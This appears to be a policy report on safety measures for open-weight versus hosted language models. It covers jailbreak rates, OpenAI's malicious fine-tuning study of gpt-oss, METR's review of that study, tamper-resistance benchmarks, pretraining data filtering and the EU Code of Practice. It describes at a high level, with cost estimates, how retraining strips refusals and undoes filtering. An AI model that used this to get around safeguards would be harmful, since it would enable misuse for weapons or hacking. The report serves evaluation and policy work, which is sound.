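Later hosted models still fail sometimes. Gray Swan estimates that a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons has a 1.4% chance of succeeding on GPT-6.2 Astra and a 5.7% chance on Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If every attempt on a model had the same independent chance, an attacker would have a 50% chance of succeeding at least once after about 50 attempts on Astra or 12 on Neon.

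A model that refuses a request once is likely to refuse it again, so real attempts are not independent. In Arena's results, M3.1 Flash's rate rose from 44.2% to 68.3% with five attempts at each request, whereas independent attempts would have raised it to about 95%.

A host can also notice that somebody keeps asking about chemical weapons and close the account, whereas someone with a downloaded copy can keep trying without anyone noticing. FAR.AI acknowledges that security staff may catch attackers who try many models, but its dollar figures measure only how hard it is to find an attack that works. Hosted scores can therefore understate the protection of a service that watches its users closely.

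Scores for hosted models also go out of date when the host fixes a weakness that a test found, which can't happen with a fixed set of weights. A fair comparison needs the test date, the model version and a list of the active safeguards. *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, an earlier article from FAR.AI, urges companies to report safety tests from before and after they add safeguards. It names OpenAI's report on its model o1 as the most transparent example.

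A company deciding whether to release a model's weights would also need an intermediate figure, measured on the model with its trained refusals but without the filters. This version is the closest to what an ordinary person would download.

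## Testing open-weight models as others could modify them

Anyone who downloads a model can retrain it to remove its refusals. Tests of the published version show what most users will get, but not how the model would behave after someone planning an attack had changed its weights.

One of OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss asks for long written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat. Human experts score about 20% on it, while the published gpt-oss models score about 0% because they refuse to answer. When OpenAI retrained gpt-oss-120b as an attacker might, the model scored higher than the experts. Someone who saw only the published model's score could have concluded that it knew nothing useful.

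Retraining can also be cheap. Casper and colleagues report that hostile fine-tuning has repeatedly undone safety training within dozens of steps, each a small adjustment to the weights. Safeguards designed to resist retraining can last longer, but even thousands of steps may take an attacker only minutes and cost tens of dollars, far less than FAR.AI's estimate for jailbreaking the hosted Claude Fable 5. Suitable training material may be harder to get. Harmless fine-tuning can also weaken refusals, so a business that adapts a model to its own documents may lose some of them without noticing.

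A host that lets customers fine-tune its models can screen the customers' training data and add examples of safe behaviour to it. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, considers these measures unreliable once the weights are widely available.

Refusal tests are still useful, since many users lack the skill or the motive to remove safeguards, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). To assess the risk from the few who have both, a developer can run a worst-case test, in which it removes the refusals itself and tries to improve the model's dangerous capabilities. This test measures how dangerous the model is without its safeguards, rather than how well the safeguards hold.

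The two kinds of test can rank models differently. Suppose one model has expert knowledge of dangerous viruses and refuses 98% of harmful requests about them, while another has little knowledge beyond a school textbook and refuses 40%. The expert model scores higher on a refusal test, but it is more dangerous once someone has retrained both.

### OpenAI's study of gpt-oss

OpenAI published *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) in August 2025, when it released gpt-oss. The researchers call their method malicious fine-tuning. They note that the developers of earlier open-weight models, such as Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3, had estimated possible harm from how often the released version refused unsafe requests.

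OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, tracks three areas of severe risk. Wallace and colleagues tested gpt-oss in two of them, biology and cybersecurity. They left out the third, self-improvement (a model's ability to speed up AI development), because they thought gpt-oss was far from dangerous there and that a little more training would hardly change that. The framework defines a "High" level of capability in each area. In biology, a model reaches this level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

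OpenAI's team imagined an attacker with technical skill and at least a million dollars' worth of computing power, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. They trained one version of gpt-oss-120b to stop refusing requests, and it then refused almost nothing while keeping its general abilities. They also trained models further in each area, giving the biology model practice with a web browser and the cybersecurity model practice on hacking challenges. OpenAI only outlined these methods and did not release the modified models.

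For comparison, the team tested DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, three open-weight models that people could already download. They also tested o3, a hosted model that OpenAI had judged to be below High. For biology, they used a version of o3 without refusals to approximate what a skilled jailbreaker might get out of it.

| Test | Retrained gpt-oss compared with o3 | Compared with open-weight models |
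|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge that biologists rarely write down | One point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in lab procedures (ProtocolQA) | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Written questions on biological threats | Worse | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Troubleshooting unpublished lab procedures | Worse | Better than all three |
| Average of four outside biology tests | About equal | 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser |
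| Professional-level hacking challenges | Worse | Not compared |
| Simulated break-ins to computer networks | Both 0% without hints | Not compared |

The outside tests came from SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks. It finished its analysis before Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out, so the comparison in that row covers only DeepSeek's model.

Retraining helped much more in biology than in cybersecurity. Most of the gain in biology came from ending the refusals and from using the browser. Neither helped with hacking, because gpt-oss had never refused the hacking tests and browsing found useful information only 4% of the time. The model mostly failed those tests for general reasons, such as managing its time badly or giving up on promising approaches.

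An attacker can also let a model attempt the same task many times. The team estimated that gpt-oss would solve 75% of the professional challenges if it had 367 attempts at each. That many attempts might be practical for a well-funded group searching public code for flaws on its own machines, but would probably expose an intruder in a live network.

### From the results to the release

OpenAI gave two reasons why the results supported a release. The first was about absolute risk, meaning how dangerous the model is in itself. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in either area even after this training. The second was about marginal risk, meaning the risk a release adds to that from existing models and tools. On most of the biology tests, at least one existing open-weight model came close to the retrained gpt-oss without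 any retraining. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a little biological risk but would not significantly advance what open models could do. They say their findings were one factor in the decision to release.

The argument about absolute risk depends on how hard the developer tried to make the model dangerous. A retrained model that reaches High is clearly dangerous, but one that falls short may do so because the developer didn't try hard enough, and a company that wants to release a model has little incentive to try harder. OpenAI made an unusually serious attempt, using its best internal training methods and a large budget. But the company acknowledges that its training data was limited, its tools were basic, and most of its biology tests used harmless tasks as stand-ins for dangerous ones.

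OpenAI's test result for gpt-oss can also go out of date. The model's weights have not changed since August 2025, but attackers can now combine them with better tools and training methods. OpenAI can repeat the test, but it cannot recall the model if the new result is worse.

The study probably overstates how far gpt-oss leads other open-weight models in biology, because the team retrained only gpt-oss and the others would probably have improved with retraining too. This strengthens OpenAI's case on marginal risk. But OpenAI did not compare gpt-oss with other open-weight models in cybersecurity, so the case for release there rests on its low absolute scores.

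The comparison with o3 is more useful for judging absolute risk than marginal risk. A downloadable model can add risk even if it is no more capable than a hosted one, because people trying to misuse o3 still have to get past OpenAI's safeguards. The comparison does show that gpt-oss was about as capable in biology as a model that OpenAI had placed below High, which is reassuring only if OpenAI set the High level in the right place.

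### METR's review of the method

Before the release, OpenAI asked the evaluation group METR and other outsiders to review its method. METR wrote in October 2025 that its reviewers had read an early draft of the study, a detailed description of the training data and tasks, and transcripts of tests on o4-mini, a hosted model on which OpenAI had first tried the method. They had also questioned OpenAI's researchers.

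OpenAI kept the review narrow. It accepted only recommendations about catastrophic risks that its staff could carry out within 14 business days, using data they could obtain. METR did not assess the model's overall capabilities or whether OpenAI should release the weights. It also didn't consider attackers with more resources than OpenAI had assumed, or what might happen if, say, a biology start-up extensively retrained the model and published the result for others to build on.

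METR made 17 recommendations, six of which it considered urgent:

| Urgent recommendation | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|
| Check the ProtocolQA test more thoroughly | Fixed a version that overstated performance and retested all models |
| Train the model on material more like ProtocolQA | Added such material |
| Show whether more computing power during a test improves results | Published graphs |
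| State what resources the attacker is assumed to have | Described the attacker's skills, data and budget |
| Separate refusals from lack of ability | Published results for a version trained only to stop refusing |
| Give clear criteria for the High level | Explained why it used ProtocolQA, but published no criteria |

METR considered the first five done and the last partly done. OpenAI says it adopted nine of the 17 recommendations, but METR lists eight in its table, apparently because it leaves out the one that OpenAI only partly adopted.

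That last recommendation matters most for the decision to release. METR noted that o3, which was close to the High level, had already beaten the experts on three of four biology tests, all but ProtocolQA. The retrained gpt-oss also fell short of the experts at finding errors in lab procedures. If OpenAI counted a model as High once it beat the experts on most tests, o3 might already qualify, and a model about equal to o3 would look much less safe to publish. OpenAI told METR that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but it did not disclose them or explain how it chose them. Outsiders can therefore check much of how OpenAI measured gpt-oss, but not how it decided the results were low enough.

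METR's independence also had limits. It worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its account before publication. METR says this did not change its conclusions. But OpenAI, which considers its drafts confidential, did ask METR to remove a comparison between the published study and an earlier draft. METR had used the comparison to discuss the criteria for High. The review is good evidence that OpenAI improved its tests on outside advice, but it is not an independent judgement that gpt-oss was safe to publish.

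### How rarely developers publish such tests

Apart from the model in OpenAI's study, Casper and colleagues knew of no frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported pre-release tests of hostile fine-tuning. Other developers may have run such tests without publishing the results.

A review from the research organisation RAND reaches a similar conclusion. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) argue that developers' usual tests suit hosted models and miss risks particular to open-weight ones. They proposed a set of proportional evaluation approaches and looked for them in the evaluations of 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all of the approaches numbered PE1 to PE4, and most met none. The review is not fully independent of the earlier finding,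 since Stephen Casper worked on both.

By these numbers, poor testing is normal among open-weight developers and doesn't set any one company apart. Cost may be part of the reason, since few universities or small companies could spend a million dollars attacking their own model, although a model much weaker than those already public hardly needs such a test. Developers also lack an agreed method. Casper and colleagues point out that the results depend heavily on how the testers retrain a model, and that a defence can survive one attack and fail against another.

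The practice does not seem to have spread since April 2026. Mistral and Amazon do not appear to have published retraining tests when they released the weights of Mistral Large 4 and Ergo.

When Mistral opened a preview of Large 4 on 6 October, it announced that security companies, vetted partners and state authorities would test a version with "reduced moderation and expanded cyber capabilities". These testers could learn more about the model's dangerous skills than they could from a refusal test. But Mistral kept training the model for about three weeks, and its score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests command-line work, rose from 28% to 41%. Anyone who tested only the first preview therefore tested a weaker model than the one Mistral published on 29 October, the same day as Nolan's (2026) report, *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*.

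When it released the weights, Mistral reported that Large 4 refuses 96.6% of malicious requests related to hacking, the highest rate it had measured among open models. DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused 51%. This difference matters to a company that puts either model behind a chatbot, but it could disappear once someone retrains both. Large 4's skills would remain, and its preview version had already solved 93% of the exercises in Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges. Mistral argues that defenders need these skills to prove that a flaw is real before they fix it. That is a reason to publish a capable model, but it doesn't show how much a retrained copy would help an attacker.

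Amazon released Ergo on 1 December, promoting its speed, low cost and results on coding and business tasks (Amazon, 2026). On a set of Amazon's own software tasks, Ergo scored 65.4%, more than any other open-weight model in the comparison and more than the previous generation of hosted models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. These results don't measure dangerous skills, but they suggest that Amazon could not assume an equally capable model was already public.

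### Marginal risk and the moving baseline

A developer that argues from marginal risk compares its model with those already available, so each release can make the next one easier to justify. Suppose a company measures a dangerous skill on a scale from 0 to 100 and considers 70 too dangerous to publish. The best open-weight model scores 50. The company publishes one that scores 54 and argues that four more points make little difference. A competitor then uses the same argument to publish a model that scores 58. If each later release also adds four points, the fifth reaches 70.

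Steps of this size are realistic, since the retrained gpt-oss scored three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1 on SecureBio's tests. Wallace and colleagues themselves warn that a series of releases could gradually reach High without any one of them standing out, and they advise developers to consider absolute as well as marginal risk.

The baseline also changes quickly. Lambert's timeline in *Open Language Models* (2026) lists GLM-5.2 in June 2026, Kimi K3 in July and GLM-5.3 in August. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the best open-weight models an average of four months behind the best closed ones between January and May 2026. The UK AI Security Institute estimated a gap of four to seven months in cybersecurity, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how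 long open-weight models took to match earlier closed models' scores. By 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Ergo was 177. A developer that repeated OpenAI's comparison today would use Kimi K3.1 Pro instead of Kimi K2, and could call a far more capable model a small addition to the baseline.

The least cautious developer can therefore set the standard for everyone else. If it publishes a dangerous model without a worst-case test, a careful rival can cite that model to justify its own release. The rival may not know how dangerous the earlier model is, because the first developer never measured it. The rival could retrain that model itself to find out, but OpenAI said it lacked the capacity to do this for every model in its comparison.

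Defenders of judging models by marginal risk can reply that withholding a model achieves little if an equally dangerous one is already public, because an attacker will download that one instead. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, notes that most capable open-weight models are Chinese and urges the US to develop safer ones. On this view, an American company that withholds its model doesn't reduce the danger and leaves the public with fewer alternatives.

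The reply is convincing when the two models are equal, but that is hard to establish. By Amazon's own figures, Ergo beats Kimi K3.1 Pro on Amazon's software tasks, 65.4% to 58.6%, but scores well below it on a test of scientific work, 21.3% to 35.7%. Neither comparison shows which model would be more useful to an attacker after retraining. An equally capable model can also add risk if it is cheaper to run or easier to retrain, and OpenAI's study did not measure these differences. Amazon promotes Ergo as one of the fastest and cheapest models available, which could appeal to criminals as well as businesses.

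The reply also doesn't solve the problem of small steps. Only a model better than the best public one raises the baseline, but even a slight improvement is enough. A developer can therefore accept the reply and still refuse to publish anything above a fixed limit. The two principles conflict only when someone else has already published a model above that limit.

Under the earlier wording of Meta's safety framework, a model with an equally capable public rival could hardly "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, however dangerous it was. The current wording is "substantially contribute", so Meta would have to judge the model's own contribution even if attackers had an alternative.

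Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI expected developers to face this problem before long. They wrote in 2025 that even small open-weight models might reach High if AI kept improving at a similar pace. They thought developers would then need new ways to release models safely, such as preventing users from retraining them for certain tasks, and that society would have to become more resilient to biological and cyber threats.

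## Filtering training data as a safeguard that survives download

Fine-tuning removes a model's refusals easily because the knowledge they withhold is still in the weights. A language model learns most of what it knows in pretraining, by predicting the next word in a huge collection of text. Developers then train it to refuse certain requests, which changes its answers but leaves most of the knowledge in place. They can also remove dangerous material from the text before pretraining. Anyone who wants the resulting model's help with that subject must first find suitable material and teach it.

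EleutherAI's blog post *Deep Ignorance* argues that refusals and input filters can work, if at all, only where people reach the model through services that the developer monitors. Filtering the training data doesn't depend on such a service, so a publisher can do it as well as a host can. It is also one of the few candidates for the tamper-resistant safeguards that the Future of Life Institute looks for in its fine-tuning indicator. The UK AI Security Institute considers it one of the two most important techniques for open-weight models, along with audits in which testers have full access to the weights.

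### How the team built an ignorant model

The blog post accompanies *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers from EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford. The researchers trained several models from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words), each with 6.9 billion parameters (individual weights). They trained one model on the complete collection of text and the others on filtered versions.

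The team wanted the filtered models to know little about the subjects in WMDP-Bio, a public test of biology that is related to bioweapons but harmless in itself. Filtering had two stages:

- Software searched every document for terms on a blocklist, which another AI model had compiled from about 24,000 documents on these subjects. Documents with fewer than two of the terms, about 92% of the total, stayed in.
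- A small classifier, trained partly on examples that experts had labelled, read the remaining documents and decided which to remove.

For the strictest version, the team skipped the classifier and removed everything the blocklist caught. A looser version used the classifier only in the last phase of training, where it removed about 5% of documents instead of 9%. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

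This kind of filter also removes a lot of harmless text. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) note that their classifier could find 98% of the relevant documents, but that only 44% of the documents it flagged were relevant.

The team also had to fix the test. In the original multiple-choice version, a model could score 46% by always picking the longest answer, compared with 25% for random guessing. The team dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. It also made a second version that hides the list of options and measures the probability the model assigns to each answer.

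On this second version, the filtered models did about as well as chance. On multiple choice, they did worse than the unfiltered model, as intended. Circuit breaking, which scrambles a finished model's internal processing of chosen subjects, lowered those scores slightly further.

The filtered models lost no measurable ability in general knowledge, common-sense reasoning or reading. But none of the models was strong. The team stopped training once the models could answer half of the original WMDP-Bio questions correctly, and never trained them to follow instructions or hold a conversation. Filtering might weaken a more capable model in ways that these tests could not detect.

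The team attacked the filtered models by retraining them on 305 million tokens of text about the subjects the filter had targeted. The safeguard held for up to 10,000 steps. Retraining on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking, but it did not restore the knowledge missing from the filtered models. Businesses could therefore adapt a filtered model to their own documents without accidentally weakening the safeguard.

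### What "over 10x more effective" compares

The UK AI Security Institute announced that filtering can be "over 10x more effective" against hostile retraining than safeguards that developers add to a finished model. The figure compares how much retraining each safeguard withstands. Earlier defences failed within several hundred steps or fewer, while the filtered models resisted for up to 10,000. The figure does not mean that a filtered model has a tenth of the knowledge or is ten times safer. When nobody changed the weights, filtering and circuit breaking worked about equally well. The team did not compare either with the filters on a hosted service.

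Other experiments have produced different ratios. Shilov and colleagues removed biology from a much smaller model trained on Wikipedia. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) removed medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous subjects, testing the removal of whole documents and of only the medical words within them. Both groups compared filtering with an unlearning method, which tries to erase a subject from a finished model.

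| Experiment | Parameters | What the filter removed | Retraining needed, compared with a defence added later |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion | Documents on weapons-related biology | More than 10 times as much |
| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million | Articles on biology, and in a stricter version related sciences too | 6.5 to 7 times |
| Rathi and Radford | 1.8 billion | Documents on medicine | 1.5 times |
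| Rathi and Radford | 1.8 billion | Medical words | 13 times |

The studies used different subjects, defences and definitions of success, so the rows are only roughly comparable. Still, the third row shows that filtering can be barely more durable than the method it is supposed to improve on. A company that says it filtered its data has therefore revealed little about how long the effect would last.

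Even 10,000 steps is a modest obstacle. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who can run 100 steps almost certainly has the equipment and skill to run thousands. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that repeating the attack would cost less than $100 in rented computing power if the attacker already has the text.

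O'Brien and colleagues think the text is the harder part for an attacker. The WMDP tests and documents cost more than $200,000 to produce, and the researchers estimate that an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars and get help from experts. Their estimate is plausible for knowledge that few people have written down, but much less so for subjects with a large public literature. They also admit that nobody understands well how good the text would have to be.

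### Information in the prompt or from a search

A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and tested models on them with and without the abstract. When the abstract was in the prompt, both the filtered models and the unfiltered one did well. A user could supply dangerous information by pasting in a text or connecting the model to a search engine.

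Circuit breaking helped here because it made the models bad at using the abstracts, so the researchers recommend combining it with filtering. But when they both retrained a model and gave it the abstract, none of the defences worked, alone or in combination.

O'Brien and colleagues argue that a model adds little if a person can find the same information with a search engine. That is convincing for a single fact, but in a long project the person also has to know what to look for and how to fit the results together. The experiment doesn't show how much a model without the relevant knowledge could help with such a project, because the team designed the questions to be trivial for anyone who had the abstract.

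Casper and colleagues note that human experts are better than beginners at finding specialist answers online, and suggest that the same may be true of models. If so, filtering would still reduce the help that a model with a search engine can give. They knew of no direct test of this in large models as of March 2026. (Two researchers, Stephen Casper and Kyle O'Brien, led the filtering experiment and also worked on this review, so it is not an outside verdict.)

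### Larger models

OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b has about 17 times as many parameters as the model in the experiment. Experiments on model size have had mixed results on whether filtering would protect such a large model better or worse.

Filtering seems to put larger models further behind unfiltered ones in the removed subject. Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. After they removed medical words from the training data, their largest model was only as good at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. When they removed whole documents instead, the fraction was about 1/30. These figures measure how little medicine the model learned, but an attacker doesn't have to make up all of the lost training. The model has already learned English and much of the neighbouring science, so it can learn the missing subject quickly.

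It is less clear whether larger models are also harder to retrain. In *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026), undoing document filtering took about 130,000 tokens of medical text in the smallest model and 100,000 in one nine times as large. Each token takes more computing power in a larger model, but retraining either model takes very little.

Maiwald and colleagues, some of them from the UK AI Security Institute, found a more encouraging trend in protein models, which learn from protein sequences instead of text. They removed viral proteins from the training data of models with up to 3 billion parameters. Restoring the lost abilities cost more for larger models, but even the largest needed less than $80 of computing power. The researchers think the cost could become a substantial obstacle for much larger models. They are extrapolating from a few small models of an unusual kind, and most of the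 data missing from those models is public.

Filtering mistakes are also more serious in larger models, because no filter finds every relevant document and larger models tend to learn more from each example. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether larger models need stricter filters, which would also remove more useful text.

Companies have published little about their own filters. At Anthropic, Chen, Tucker and colleagues removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from a model's training data (*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, 2025). This cut the model's accuracy on a test of harmful abilities by 33%, measured relative to random guessing, and preserved its useful abilities. The effect was much smaller than in O'Brien and colleagues' second test, where the model showed near-total ignorance.

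Casper and colleagues report that OpenAI's researchers found filtering ineffective for gpt-oss. Companies rarely disclose how much data they remove or how they remove it, so outsiders cannot tell whether filtering failed because of the model's size, the choice of subject or a weak filter.

### Hacking and ordinary programming

Filtering works best when the dangerous knowledge is precise and comes from a small share of the training documents. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is why filtering can suppress specialist biology knowledge but has failed to stop models from producing toxic language, which needs no special knowledge. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), a supplement to the International AI Safety Report, also says that filtering may work better against complex harms, such as help with developing weapons, than against offensive text.

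Hacking is complex too, but much of what a hacker needs to know is also in ordinary programming guides and reports of security flaws, which programmers read to avoid or repair those flaws. Removing this material could make a model worse at programming, the closest subject to hacking. When Rathi and Radford filtered out medical words, their model also became slightly worse at biology, the closest subject they had meant to keep. Bengio and colleagues describe programming as highly valuable for legitimate uses, and few companies would accept even a small loss of programming ability.

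A developer could remove only the most specialised material, such as finished attack programs. This might make a model less useful to beginners, but none of the filtering experiments described here tested hacking, and Casper and colleagues list it as an open question. A strong programming model might also be able to reconstruct much of the missing material. Since the retrained gpt-oss failed hacking challenges mostly for reasons not specific to hacking, a model that is better at long tasks would probably also be better at hacking, even if its developer had removed every document on the subject.

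### Training that is meant to resist tampering

Developers can also try to make a finished model's safeguards harder to remove. Some methods simulate an attacker's retraining and adjust the model until the attack works less well. Others, including circuit breaking, disrupt how the model processes dangerous subjects.

The inventors of such methods often report that their defences withstand retraining on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. According to Casper and colleagues, the most durable lasted only several hundred steps when other researchers attacked them. A defence can look strong simply because its inventors tested it against a badly chosen attack.

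Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, tried to prevent this by searching for the most effective settings for each attack. They tested nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models, including five versions of a Llama model that other researchers had hardened in different ways. An attack counted only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a general test. Every model, including the hardened ones, was vulnerable to at least one attack. They focused on refusals and did not test models with filtered training data, so their results are strong evidence against the hardening methods but don't show how well filtering would have worked.

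Methods that work during pretraining look more promising. Glarou and Jaggi first filtered out medical documents. Then, after every 50 ordinary training steps, they added one step that made the model worse at predicting a sample of the removed text. In a model with about one billion parameters, an attacker needed 20 times as much medical text to undo this as to undo filtering alone. In their smallest model, the attacker needed only three times as much.

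Even with a twentyfold increase, the attack took only about 2.1 million tokens, or 0.01% of the amount used in pretraining. Glarou and Jaggi counted the attack as successful once the model could predict medical articles as well as an unfiltered model. On medical questions, their models kept some advantage over filtered ones for longer.

Shilov and colleagues reserved some of the model's weights for biology, the subject they wanted to remove. During training, text labelled as biology could change only those weights, and after training, they set the weights to zero. Undoing this took 92 million tokens of further training, the same as for their strictest filter. Their method worked better with mislabelled documents, but learning general knowledge took about 6% more computing power.

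O'Brien and colleagues also trained filtered models on documents with deliberate errors about the dangerous subjects, expecting this to make the models even harder to retrain. It brought no convincing improvement and often raised the models' test scores.

### How far filtered data can replace a hosted filter

For a publisher, the main advantage of filtering training data is that the safeguard stays with every copy of the weights. It works offline, and users have no switch to turn it off. Clever prompts cannot extract knowledge the model never had, although they can extract whatever the filter missed.

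How well a filtered downloadable model resists a determined attacker compared with a hosted one depends on the host. Undoing the filter in the 6.9-billion-parameter model would cost less than $100 in computing power, plus the cost of the material. FAR.AI's estimates for jailbreaking hosted models ranged from tens of dollars to more than $14,000. But a host can block a jailbreak once it notices it, while one person can retrain a downloaded model and share the result with everyone else. A developer that has filtered its data therefore still needs to run a worst-case fine-tuning test before release.

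Filtered training data is also much harder to update than a host's filter. If scientists discover a new danger, a host can add it to the filter within days. A publisher would have to retrain the model, perhaps from the beginning, and people could go on using the old version. The same applies if the publisher finds that its filter missed dangerous documents.

A model that lacks knowledge of a subject does not necessarily refuse questions about it. Rathi and Radford's filtered models sometimes gave fluent but false medical answers, which could harm someone who asked in good faith. Training the models to refuse medical questions can help. After this training, the model trained without medical words refused them about twice as often as the unfiltered model and still answered ordinary requests. The model trained without medical documents could hardly tell medical questions from ordinary ones.

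A host can also make exceptions, such as letting a vaccine laboratory ask questions it blocks for everyone else, whereas a publisher's data filter affects all users alike. The laboratory could restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the model on its own papers, but anyone else with such papers could do the same.

Developers that both host and publish models have more options. Maiwald and colleagues point out that reserving part of a model for knowledge of a dangerous subject produces two versions from one training run. A developer could publish the version without that part and host the complete one for trusted users. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a host could instead run a filtered model and give only trusted users access to a database of sensitive research.

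## The EU Code of Practice and other rules written for both kinds of release

When the Future of Life Institute asked companies whether they could roll back a model worldwide, Z.AI could answer yes without specifying whether it meant its own service or every copy of GLM-5. Lawmakers can't leave this unclear, because a company that faces a fine needs to know what the law requires of it when other people run its model on their own machines.

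The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce their models' risks. Much of the detail is in a Code of Practice written by independent experts and published in July 2025. The European Commission, the EU's executive, describes the Code on its page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* as a voluntary tool for showing compliance with the Act. The Commission focuses its enforcement for companies that sign on whether they follow the Code, while other companies must show compliance in some other way.

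The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio et al., 2025) contains ten commitments. Some specify a result, such as keeping a model's risks acceptable, and let the company choose how to achieve it. Others name a control, such as encrypting the weights. The difference matters because a publisher may be unable to use a host's control but able to reach the same result another way. The preamble states that more efficient methods with equal or better results deserve recognition, but only the rules on security explicitly let companies substitute other measures.

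### Where the open-source exemptions end

The Act has looser rules for open-source models up to a certain level of capability. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, developers don't have to keep the usual technical documentation for free, open-source models that pose no systemic risk. The Act defines systemic risk as a risk that is specific to models at least as capable as the most advanced ones and whose effects can spread widely. As adopted, the Act presumes that a model is this capable if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

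A university that publishes a small model therefore has few duties, while a company that publishes a frontier model has the same safety duties as a company that hosts one. The rules depend on how dangerous a model might be, unlike a scorecard criterion on banning users.

The Code's copyright chapter gives open-source developers a separate duty. Most developers must prohibit copyright infringement in their acceptable use policies. Open-source licences generally don't restrict use, so developers of open-source models must instead warn users against infringement in the documentation, as the law firm Gilbert + Tobin explains. The safety chapter has no separate duties for publishers. It relies mostly on words such as "appropriate", which the Code defines as suitable and necessary for the purpose.

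### Monitoring and outside evaluators

After release, signatories must gather information about a model's abilities, behaviour and effects, so that they can tell whether its risks are still acceptable. The Code requires this result and lists 11 methods that signatories must consider but need not all use. Some methods, such as logging requests and answers in a way that protects privacy, suit companies that host their models. One, monitoring a model's hidden reasoning, is explicitly for models whose weights are not public. A company that releases a model for download can still offer rewards for reported flaws, provide forms for reporting incidents, support outside research, and search malware and public forums for signs of how people use the model.

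A company that builds its own products on the model must monitor those too. If DeepSeek had signed the Code and the chapter applied to its model, it would have to monitor its own chatbot even though the model's weights are open, and also look for misuse of downloaded copies.

The rule is less clear about when monitoring ends. The period lasts until the model's retirement "from being made available on the market". A publisher might argue that this is the day it takes down its download page, although people would still be using their copies.

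Signatories must also give independent evaluators free access to the model after release. They can do this in several ways, including through an API or by publishing the weights, so a developer that publishes its weights meets part of the duty automatically. But evaluators must also get the version with the fewest safeguards. OpenAI made a version of gpt-oss without refusals for its own tests and did not release it. If the duty applied to a model like gpt-oss, the developer would also have to let evaluators use the version without refusals, perhaps on the developer's own servers. Evaluators could remove the refusals themselves, but that would take time and might work less well.

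Qualified outsiders must also test the model before release. A company can skip this if the model is about as safe as one it has already assessed, or if it looked for evaluators early and found none. The tests must draw out at least as much of the model's ability as the relevant attackers could, and the Code gives fine-tuning as one method. For an open-weight model, this nearly requires the kind of worst-case test that few publishers have reported.

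### Reporting serious incidents

Signatories must report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models. The deadline for the first report depends on the harm:

| Harm in which the model played a part | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights | 5 days |
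| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days |

The five-day deadline runs from when the company learns of its model's involvement. The publisher of a downloadable model has no logs to search and may hear of a spying campaign only months later, so it could meet the deadline and still report the campaign long after it ended.

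The Code specifies a process for tracking and reporting incidents that publishers of downloadable models can follow. They must check news, police reports, social media and research for incidents, and tell users and other companies how to report them. Companies have to provide information only to the best of their knowledge and can record what they don't know. A full report should include the requests that led to the harm. A publisher often cannot obtain these, but it can say so in the report and still comply.

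### Staged release and safeguards that hold

Under the Code, safeguards must be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", for example against jailbreaks and fine-tuning, and must suit the way the company releases the model. This requirement specifies a result that is hard for publishers to achieve, since every model tested in TamperBench was vulnerable to at least one attack. A publisher can comply more easily if its model is too weak to cause serious harm even without safeguards.

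The EU Code of Practice lists staged access as one of eight examples of safeguards. A company could open an API to vetted users first, expand access as it learns from monitoring, or hold back the weights initially. Publishers can also use other safeguards on the list, such as filtering training data, training the model to refuse and supplying safety tools to others.

Mistral, which signed the Code, followed this pattern with Large 4, offering a hosted preview before the weights. But it promised the weights by the end of October in the same announcement that described its tests with outside partners. A staged release protects people only if the company is willing to withhold the weights when tests go badly, and setting the date in advance made that harder for Mistral.

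The chapter also requires the company to withhold a model, restrict access to it, withdraw it or recall it, "as necessary", if its risks turn out to be unacceptable. These specific controls do little about copies that people have already downloaded.

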